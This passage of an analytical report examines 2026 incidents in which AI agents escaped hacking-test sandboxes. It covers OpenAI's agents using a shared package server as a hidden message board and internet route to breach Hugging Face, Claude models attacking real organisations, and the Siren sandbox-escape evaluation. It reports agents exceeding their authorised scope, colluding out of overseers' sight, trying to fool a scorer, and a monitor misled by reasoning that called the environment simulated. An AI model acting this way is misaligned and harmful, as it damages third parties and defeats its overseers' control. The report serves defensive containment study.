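| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
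| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Incident flagged, thanks to the model's own comments |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. These percentages aren't chances of success, because the effect of a block depends on what happens next. The cyber classifiers can end a session after one flagged turn, whereas auto mode lets the agent try something else. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again, but Anthropic didn't test enough to say how often it would eventually have got past the blocks.

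The most worrying result is that the offline monitor treated Mythos 5's activity as permitted because the model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though, since the same monitor caught the internal model's incident only because that model wrote about the harm it had done.

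Tests like these overstate how well a monitor would have worked at the time. The people running them know which behaviour to look for, and OpenAI says it improved its monitor's detection of this behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". A good score therefore shows that the monitor can detect an attack its builders have already studied, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor would detect the next one, which may look different.

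Rerunning a monitor on known incidents also doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every incident but would be unusable. When Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, the first filter flagged under 2% of them, which still left 9.2 million for a second model to review.

Someone also has to act on a monitor's alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Even if a better monitor had given an extra day's warning, someone would still have had to understand the alert and stop the agents in time to prevent the breach.

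*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, takes a harsher view, arguing that reasonable monitoring, including what OpenAI already does for its products, would have caught the incident. That seems fair, since the agents' behaviour was not well hidden, but it is more a point about where monitoring is used than about how accurate it is. The commentary also objects to OpenAI describing such safeguards as reducing misalignment, because catching bad behaviour doesn't change what the model is inclined to do.

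The results for auto mode and the cyber classifiers are probably the most informative, because Anthropic hadn't built either check for this kind of failure and couldn't have tuned them to incidents it didn't yet know about. The 1% result also deserves weight, since a company gains nothing from making its own monitor look bad.

### How much a second check adds

Stacking guardrails helps less when they miss the same actions. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 bad actions and the first check misses 17% of them, or 170. A hypothetical second check would miss 10% of the 1,000, or 100. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of the 170, and 17 bad actions get past both. But if all 100 actions that the second check misses are among the 170, then 100 get past both.

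The number to measure is therefore the second check's miss rate on the actions the first one lets through. In the example, that rate is 10% if the errors are independent and about 59% in the worst case, even though the second check's overall miss rate is the same in both cases.

In Anthropic's experiment with testers, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. The other 110 would have got past both, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through. The numbers are small, but a tired reviewer checking the commands that auto mode let through would have stopped very few of them.

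Checks that use different information are less likely to miss the same cases. Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from auto mode's classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Auto mode blocked most of what Mythos 5 did, while the offline monitor read the model's reasoning and accepted it. The internal model's attack looked much like an ordinary exercise to auto mode, but the offline monitor detected it from the model's own words. Three incidents are too few to establish a rate, but they support pairing a check on actions with a separate check on reasoning.

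Two checks can also fail together if they depend on the same passwords or logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. An intruder who can switch off one monitor with a stolen password may be able to switch off others that use the same password.

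### Testing with the guardrails off

Developers have a strong reason to run hacking tests without their product guardrails, because those guardrails block the skill being tested. When Anthropic ran its cyber classifiers on the incident records, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while processing the instructions, probably because the instructions described an attack. If the classifiers had been on during the test, they would have stopped it almost immediately.

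If an agent escapes the sandbox while the guardrails are off, nothing else limits the damage. OpenAI accepts that tests without blocking classifiers need strong sandboxing, and Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both companies relied on isolation that failed, and had left off guardrails that might have stopped the agents afterwards.

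Even a monitor that stops the agent can stay on during a test if it acts only on attempts to leave the exercise, because the test isn't meant to measure attacks on a third party's server. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

Such a monitor is hard to build for a hacking test, because permitted and forbidden attacks can use the same commands. Anthropic suspects that auto mode blocked so little of the internal model's attack partly because it had instructions not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise. Permitted and forbidden attacks often differ only in their target, so the monitor needs a precise statement of which systems the exercise includes.

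## How far can instructions limit the damage?

A developer can give the agent, as well as the monitor, a precise statement of which systems an exercise includes. The statement takes almost no effort to write, and it can stay in place during a hacking test because telling a model which machines it may attack doesn't prevent the test from measuring how well it attacks them. The model may not keep to the statement, however, and Anthropic has published a good deal of evidence since the summer of 2026 on whether models do.

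### What the instruction should contain

The first thing to specify in the instructions is scope, meaning the systems and actions that the task authorises. In one experiment, Anthropic used the wording "Only the hosts, services, and accounts explicitly named in your task are in scope". This works like an allowlist, so the developer doesn't have to foresee every system the agent might come across.

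Instructions need to forbid some actions even within the permitted scope, such as publishing to a package index that the agent is allowed to download from. They should also make clear which systems are real. Developers often use imitation companies and websites in tests, and an agent that mistakes a real company for an imitation may attack it without recognising the harm.

The agent also needs a stopping rule. If the missing package doesn't exist, an agent told only to make the tests pass has a reason to keep widening its search.

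### The Siren evaluation

Anthropic measured the effect of such instructions with Siren, an evaluation it published on 24 November 2026. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish.

The researchers built 26 sandboxes, from light process separation to full virtual machines, and derived more than 1,700 scenarios from them. Each sandbox had a configuration mistake or a publicly known flaw that was easy to find, so the test measured willingness more than skill. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the tasks were ordinary system administration, and a model couldn't finish some of them without leaving the sandbox. The bait outside was an important file, a credential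 or an imitation of an internet service. To add temptation, some text called for a thorough search or stressed urgency, but none of it permitted leaving. A second, sealed sandbox surrounded the whole test, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

Siren records whether a model looked at or tried to access anything outside the sandbox, whether it used the bait, and whether that use was "misaligned", meaning that no reasonable reading of the scenario permits it. Four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked or reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case, in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command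 with it, having concluded that the task allows this.

Press reports often gave only the lower figures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reported that the recent models "fell for the honeypot trap" 0.6 to 1.6% of the time, which sounds as if they otherwise stayed inside. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, correctly explains that these are rates of misuse, and that the same models tried to reach outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios. The higher figures matter more for judging containment, because once a model is outside, only its own judgement prevents misuse unless another safeguard is running.

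Anthropic then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt. Among other things, the rules forbade reading the host's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to unapproved destinations. They also required the model to stop and report if it needed access it hadn't been given. With these additions, models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often, and recent models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer.

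Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios with the rules in place. This is a different measure from its 25.8% rate of misaligned use, which comes from the test without the rules. A fall from 21–32% to about 2% is a reduction of roughly 90% or more, so the 68% at the bottom of Anthropic's range must belong to one of the two older models. The same six rules were much less effective on a model that was more prone to leaving.

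The wording of the task mattered too. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that the researchers removed parts of the tempting text to see which had an effect. Phrases about searching more widely appeared to lead models outside the sandbox. A developer who writes "look everywhere" may mean everywhere in the project, but unless the instructions state the scope, the agent has to guess.

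These rates don't estimate how often agents leave their sandboxes in ordinary use, since Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt them. Sonnet 5.5 also raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 67% of scenarios, and the two older models did so in 29% and 36%. Anthropic can't tell whether the recent models hold back because they suspect a test or because of their training. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports O'Rahilly's remark that, in other experiments, Claude may have kept to limits better when it took the situation as real. If so, suspicion would have made the models behave worse in Siren than in real use, but the remark is too brief to settle the question.

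### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI reports a larger effect from its own replication of the Hugging Face incident. Using its production harness and system prompt reduced the model's propensity to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt contributed. The harness alone could have caused much of the fall, for instance by giving the agent different tools. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to run the production prompt in the evaluation harness and the evaluation prompt in the production harness. Siren is more informative here because Anthropic tested the added text separately from its other measures.

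The size of the reduction also depends on the starting prompt. OpenAI says the original evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". If the replication began from a similar prompt, some of the reduction may come from removing encouragement to attack rather than adding a limit. We also can't tell the remaining risk from a ratio alone. A hundredfold reduction from 50% would still leave one run in 200.

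### When the instruction is false

In four hacking exercises run for Anthropic, the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts named the systems in scope or limited where the model could search for the flag, the hidden text it had to retrieve. In seven runs, models attacked real organisations.

Telling a model that it has no internet access when it does can do more harm than saying nothing. If the model then reaches real websites, it may conclude that they are simulated, because that fits its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 reasoned this way after planning to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model recognised that publishing to the real PyPI would be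 an actual attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that its surroundings were simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It published the package, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic called the models' false belief "arguably" reasonable and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind. It had shown other copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its actions. The false instruction probably started the error, but the model had plenty of evidence to correct it.

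The lack of a scope statement caused separate damage. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the two had nearly the same name and the site was reachable. An early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, yet it broke into a stranger's machine without questioning whether it had permission. Correcting the statement about the internet might not have helped with either model, but a list of permitted systems would have directly addressed their mistake. Anthropic thinks a clear scope statement would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether.

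### Evidence of reality and evidence of permission

Anthropic tested some of these explanations by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in the record after editing what it has just read. For Opus 4.7, the researchers added signs that the target was real or that the attack was unauthorised.

| Added to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site | Reruns in which it tried to change data, bypass a login or scan |
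|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the company existed made almost no difference, since the model already believed that. Signs that it lacked permission sharply reduced the attack.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. The researchers reran it from just before it committed to the PyPI plan and added realistic details, such as genuine-looking certificates. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without these details. It abandoned the original route in every rerun only when a line in the tool output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Even then,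 it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

A plain statement therefore worked on both models, but in the real incidents nobody could have made one about the internet connection, because Anthropic and its partner didn't know it was open. It seems safer to write instructions that remain true if the isolation fails. For example, the developer could write, "You are not permitted to use the internet. If you find a connection, treat everything on it as real, stop and report it." These experiments didn't test that wording, but it makes clear what the agent is permitted to do, which is the information Opus 4.7 responded to, and it doesn't encourage the agent to assume a live website is an imitation.

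The scope reminder also worked less well the earlier it came. When the researchers inserted it just before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. The figure fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity came between the reminder and the action, and to 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

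That is a serious weakness for long tasks. The incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start could be more than a thousand actions old by the time it was needed. A harness can repeat the scope statement at every turn, which would add little overhead, but Anthropic tested single reminders over a few turns, not constant repetition over a day. Resampling also starts from a record already full of the model's misbehaviour, so a scope statement given at the outset might work better than these figures indicate, because it could keep that misbehaviour from building up.

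### A way to stop

OpenAI lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the main causes of the Hugging Face incident. Its agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they spent more effort.

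An internal Anthropic research model faced a similar problem when its target machine shut down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target elsewhere and attacked a real company's systems. Anthropic later resampled the run with an added instruction saying that if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, the model could end the task without penalty by using a particular command and giving a valid reason. When the reruns started from the point where the target disappeared, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. When they started from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. A stopping rule therefore seems to work best when the agent has it before it starts looking for alternatives.

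The abort command also has to work. The early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving another machine the same network address. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it broke into the stranger's machine.

In Siren, Anthropic gave models a tool for reporting a flaw in the sandbox to the people running it, which lowered the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. A second tool let them check whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the recent models reached outside in 1.1 to 10% of scenarios. Combining the tools with the six rules and auto mode produced the biggest improvement. Misaligned use fell to zero for five of the models and from 25.8% to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

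### Clear instructions that failed

Anthropic also rebuilt the hacking incidents as a fully simulated exercise in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 went outside that scope and took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

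The rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also said, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. This only partly excuses the behaviour, because Mythos 5 wrongly made the same claim about the real internet.

Rates also vary greatly between tests. In another set of simulated tasks, which a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox, Mythos 5.1 made no escape attempts. In Siren, however, its misaligned use rate was 12.7%. A developer who had run only the first test might have concluded that Mythos 5.1 would reliably stay inside its sandbox.

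Training affects how well any instruction works. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic told models that exploiting an unrelated flaw wouldn't count as a solution. None of its eight production models attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic also had early training tasks that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting failure at an obstacle, but left them out of the final version, partly from concern that they made the model lazy. It now admits that this was a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

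Clear instructions have also failed outside Anthropic's tests. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built for long-running tasks had posted to public GitHub despite being clearly told not to. OpenAI's preset allowlist for its coding agent includes GitHub, so unless the programmer also blocks uploads, a written rule may be the only thing stopping an agent that can download code from publishing code there too.

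Other agents can also weaken an instruction's effect. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent that wanted to run code on the company's systems reasoned that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents wrongly trusting goals passed on by their peers.

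### Fewer incidents, same worst case

Instructions are a strong way to make escape attempts less frequent, since a few lines of text cut attempts to leave the sandbox by at least two-thirds in every model Siren tested. They can also cover cases where technical limits are too coarse, as with the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. Kaviani says, according to ETV Bharat, that models will keep finding unknown flaws even as companies strengthen their systems. If models can get out more often, containment will depend more on whether they try to.

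The opposing view is that instructions don't limit what an agent can do in a run where it disregards them. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that Anthropic says in its documentation for managed agents that model behaviour is not a security control. BTW Media similarly argues that the hacking exercises should restart only if network and identity controls keep agents away from unauthorised systems, whatever the model infers about what is real.

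The second position seems right about how strong the isolation should be, mainly because of the number of runs. If an agent reaches outside in 2% of runs, a developer who performs 1,000 runs should expect about 20 cases. The true rate may be far lower and still lead to harm. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access found six that compromised real organisations, or about one in 23,500. A better prompt might have prevented all six. But where agents can pass discoveries to one another, as OpenAI's did, a single agent that ignores its instructions can let others exploit a flaw they would never have found themselves.

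## Was OpenAI's containment reasonable before the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries through a package server, which also gave them a way onto the internet. OpenAI had meant to prevent both. To judge whether its containment was reasonable, we need to know how it was supposed to work and what the company's staff saw in the two months before the breach.

### What OpenAI had built

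In its technical report, OpenAI says it gave each training or test run its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. It controlled the container's network access separately. Agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking test at the centre of the incident, had no direct internet access. They installed packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory did have internet access, so it could fetch packages it didn't already hold. Some other workloads could also get web content through an intermediary called WebCache.

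OpenAI meant the ExploitGym agents to work without seeing or helping one another. It had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, and the product safeguards were off, so containment depended mostly on isolation.

The technical report lists the risks these controls were meant to address, including uncontrolled outgoing traffic, connections to forbidden destinations and poor records of what each model did on the network. The list doesn't include agents attacking the package server or using it to communicate.

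### From a note in May to an outage in July

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it couldn't access. OpenAI hadn't intended to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database and deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" This was the first unauthorised message. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own.

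The separation between agents had failed without a break-in. OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory login so that they could install packages, and that login also let them leave files for other agents to read.

The network boundary failed on 26 May, when agents got Artifactory to send requests to the internet for them, partly by using information from the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache and access tokens they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting that episode with the later attack. One of OpenAI's internal teams observed both failures around this time, about six weeks before the breach, when it saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

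On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a search for other services on the network and raised an alert. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents kept using the server heavily for another week, until it failed late on 4 July.

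On 5 July, responders found an account that agents had created and software they had installed to run commands on the server. The responders recognised that someone had taken administrator-level control. Over two days they rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and told JFrog about the flaw. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

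### Six days in July

Agents were back on the internet within about a day. The rebuilt server still had its own connection, and they found new ways to make it send their requests. By that evening they also had a new message board, which didn't require a login.

On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines hosting their containers. One tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then went through Artifactory instead. The rule against direct connections worked as designed, but the exception for packages made it ineffective.

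The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

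None of OpenAI's controls ended the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.

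Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and a security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the test. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

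### Why one shared server undid two boundaries

A package server of this kind takes requests from many sandboxes, fetches what they need from the internet and keeps copies for later requests. An agent that can control what the server fetches has internet access, even though its own sandbox has none. If an agent can add to the stored copies, it can also send a message to every other agent using the server.

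Wijk and colleagues conducted an independent investigation for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, covering mostly 7 to 13 July. They note that Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. The agents on the main board wrote to it with only the permissions needed to install packages. Some first realised that other agents were present when they saw which packages those agents were installing.

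The two failures made each other worse. Because the agents had a message board, a way out found by one was available to every agent that could read the board, so the others did not have to start from nothing. Earlier agents also left key material in Artifactory's storage, which a different OpenAI model found in a separate test on 19 July and used to become an administrator.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help their peers and because they thought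 the results would be useful. Keeping agents apart was therefore important, because it would have limited one agent's bad idea to one run.

These figures are estimates. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they caught it making errors. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so their findings cover what the agents did but not whether the containment was reasonable.

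### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's analysis suggests that the test itself contributed to agents' use of the message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and the test sometimes allowed far more than OpenAI's products do.

Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from the test's creators, who think 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check which flaw an agent used. A model could therefore pass some "impossible" tasks by another method.

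The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of setting up the board. They believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained the wrong way, but OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

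### A tested sandbox and unknown flaws

OpenAI's main defence is that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and that agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew of the flaw. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. If JFrog hadn't found these in its own product, a customer could hardly have been expected to know about them.

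The package server also had a sensible purpose. It kept thousands of containers from contacting public package sites directly and made installation more reliable. OpenAI says its controls "balanced security and utility based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time".

OpenAI was also paying some attention to isolation. The Stack, a technology news site, described a talk on 1 July in which Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, argued for running agents in microVMs and prioritizing security over performance. He warned that a model might try to take over a system because it was too eager to help. Agents had taken over Artifactory five days before the talk, though nothing suggests that he knew.

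The behaviour on the message board also surprised specialists. One of the METR and Redwood investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. It would be harsh to fault OpenAI for not predicting that hundreds of agents would divide up the work of attacking another company.

But this defence is only partial. The May message board didn't depend on a software flaw, so better knowledge of Artifactory's bugs wouldn't have prevented it. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine through a flaw that was already public, although this was after the breach. The eight flaws also count partly against OpenAI, because its own models were able to find such flaws. OpenAI could have told them to attack Artifactory before relying on it to contain them.

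### The connection that critics would have removed

Several security specialists objected to the package server's connection more than to the sandbox itself. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving agents access to such a server was "entirely unnecessary". He suggested having them ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put the package where the sandboxed agents could read but not change it.

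This design would have addressed both weaknesses. A read-only store with no internet connection can't fetch web pages for an agent, and agents can't leave notes in it unless they first break into it. The cloud version of Codex already follows a similar principle by default. The drawback is that someone has to predict what agents will need or handle requests as they arise, which would slow down a test with tens of thousands of agents. That drawback seems acceptable for a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

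Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence at a unit of the security company Sophos, went further. He called the sandbox "insufficient for the model" and said such a test should have no internet connection, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. Ji suggested that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in directly, and that they should be able to cut off a model's network access by hand. Her colleague Colin Shea-Blymyer said in the same article that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy" with its tests.

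In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) called the arrangement "just bad design" because every agent could reach one component that had network access. He compared it with web browsers, whose makers assume that an attacker will eventually get through the sandbox and so limit what the attacker can reach from there. This answers the argument about unknown flaws better than the other criticisms do, because a designer can consider what would happen if an agent took over a server without knowing which flaw the server has. An agent that took over Artifactory would have internet access.

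There had also been public examples of this kind of failure. In *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, Olson mentions recent research in which AI coding tools, including one of OpenAI's, escaped their limits by manipulating trusted software outside the sandbox. She concludes that OpenAI probably shouldn't build systems with advanced hacking skills if it can't contain them. This argument against developing such models only holds if OpenAI couldn't have contained them adequately, but Keirstead's proposal suggests that a much better design was available.

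OpenAI didn't answer The Stack's questions about its sandboxes. Its president, Greg Brockman, told CNN that the company was looking at "every single piece of our pipeline". In the technical report a month later, OpenAI largely accepted the point about shared services, writing that withholding direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could reach and exploit services that offered another way out.

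### Warnings before the breach

Keirstead also said that there appeared to be no monitoring of the environment beyond records of the models' output. The technical report shows that he was wrong, though the facts are hardly better for OpenAI. Its security tools had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the company wasn't reading the agents' reasoning during these tests.

OpenAI may also have received more general warnings. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* relays a Financial Times report based on more than half a dozen people familiar with the matter. Some of them said OpenAI had been told that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, after earlier tests in which models escaped their environments and attempted real damage. In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, Newport took this as evidence that OpenAI was "playing fast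 and loose" with safety principles to catch up with Anthropic. His criticism rests on the same anonymous sources, so it doesn't add independent support. The events of late May, which OpenAI has confirmed, are stronger evidence that the company had reason to worry.

During its review, OpenAI's public answer was that the breach was "an unprecedented incident", according to a spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 26 August, the company gave a more candid answer in a technical report and an accompanying blog post. In the report, it says only that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it admits a failure, saying they "should have". OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled those signals.

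The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. The responders had just learned that agents in a hacking test could find an unknown flaw in Artifactory and take control of it. They had fixed that flaw and may reasonably have thought that the problem was solved. But the rebuilt server still ran Artifactory, many agents still shared it, and it was still connected to the internet. The fix would contain the agents only if they couldn't find another flaw.

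### The new isolation rules

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment completely. It also denied all outgoing network access at first, and it required every workload in the environment to use a microVM, which implies that some hadn't before. The longer-term rules it set out in August correspond closely to what went wrong.

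| Weakness in the incident | New rule |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a server that had access | Technical controls bar high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access |
| Agents took control of the machines around their containers | High-risk or untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| The package server offered a way around the network limits | Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and across the whole cluster |
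| Many workloads shared one weakly protected service | OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace each service that agents can still reach |
| Agents with stolen credentials opened new network routes into OpenAI's systems | Workloads and compromised services must not be able to change their own network limits |

OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack these environments regularly, so that it can find flaws before agents in a test do. The company paused some training while it made these changes.

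As an exception to the rule on internet access, high-risk workloads may use a service that supplies stored web content when a specific task needs it. Such a service could have the same weakness as Artifactory if agents can write to it, see one another's requests or use it to send data out. The risk is real, because agents used WebCache to create a Hugging Face repository in May. The exception will be safe only if OpenAI designs the service assuming that agents will attack it.

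### What OpenAI could and couldn't have foreseen

OpenAI couldn't have known about the particular flaws in Artifactory and Hugging Face. It probably couldn't have foreseen the scale of the cooperation either, or that agents would attack an outside company to study a scoring rule that wasn't in use. If the breach had happened in early May, with no earlier incidents, the containment would arguably have been reasonable for its time, although a safer way to supply packages existed.

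By the end of May that case was much weaker, because staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders again saw agents misusing Artifactory and let the test continue. On 5 July, others found that agents had taken control of the server, and the tests restarted two days later.

Different people saw different parts of this, and the leaders in July lacked information their colleagues had. That may excuse individuals, but it doesn't make the company's containment any better, since passing on such observations is part of running a dangerous test. The July responders also didn't need the full history, because their findings on 5 July were enough to show that a hacking test shouldn't restart while agents could reach a server with an internet connection. OpenAI cut that connection on 20 July, the same day it decided to.

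## Who must check the isolation when another party builds the test?

OpenAI ran the package server that its agents exploited, so securing the server was clearly OpenAI's responsibility. Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside firm builds the test. In 2026, Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking tests that Irregular, a security-testing company, had built for Anthropic. According to Anthropic, neither company knew that the tests were connected to the internet.

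### How both sides can miss an open connection

A hacking test needs a network of practice machines with planted weaknesses, a fictional company and a hidden flag. Anthropic says outside firms give it more varied tests than it could build alone, as well as an independent assessment of its models. According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's reply to the July disclosure, the company typically has 48 to 72 hours for a job that involves at least thousands of simulations, on both the model awaiting release and a second model for comparison.

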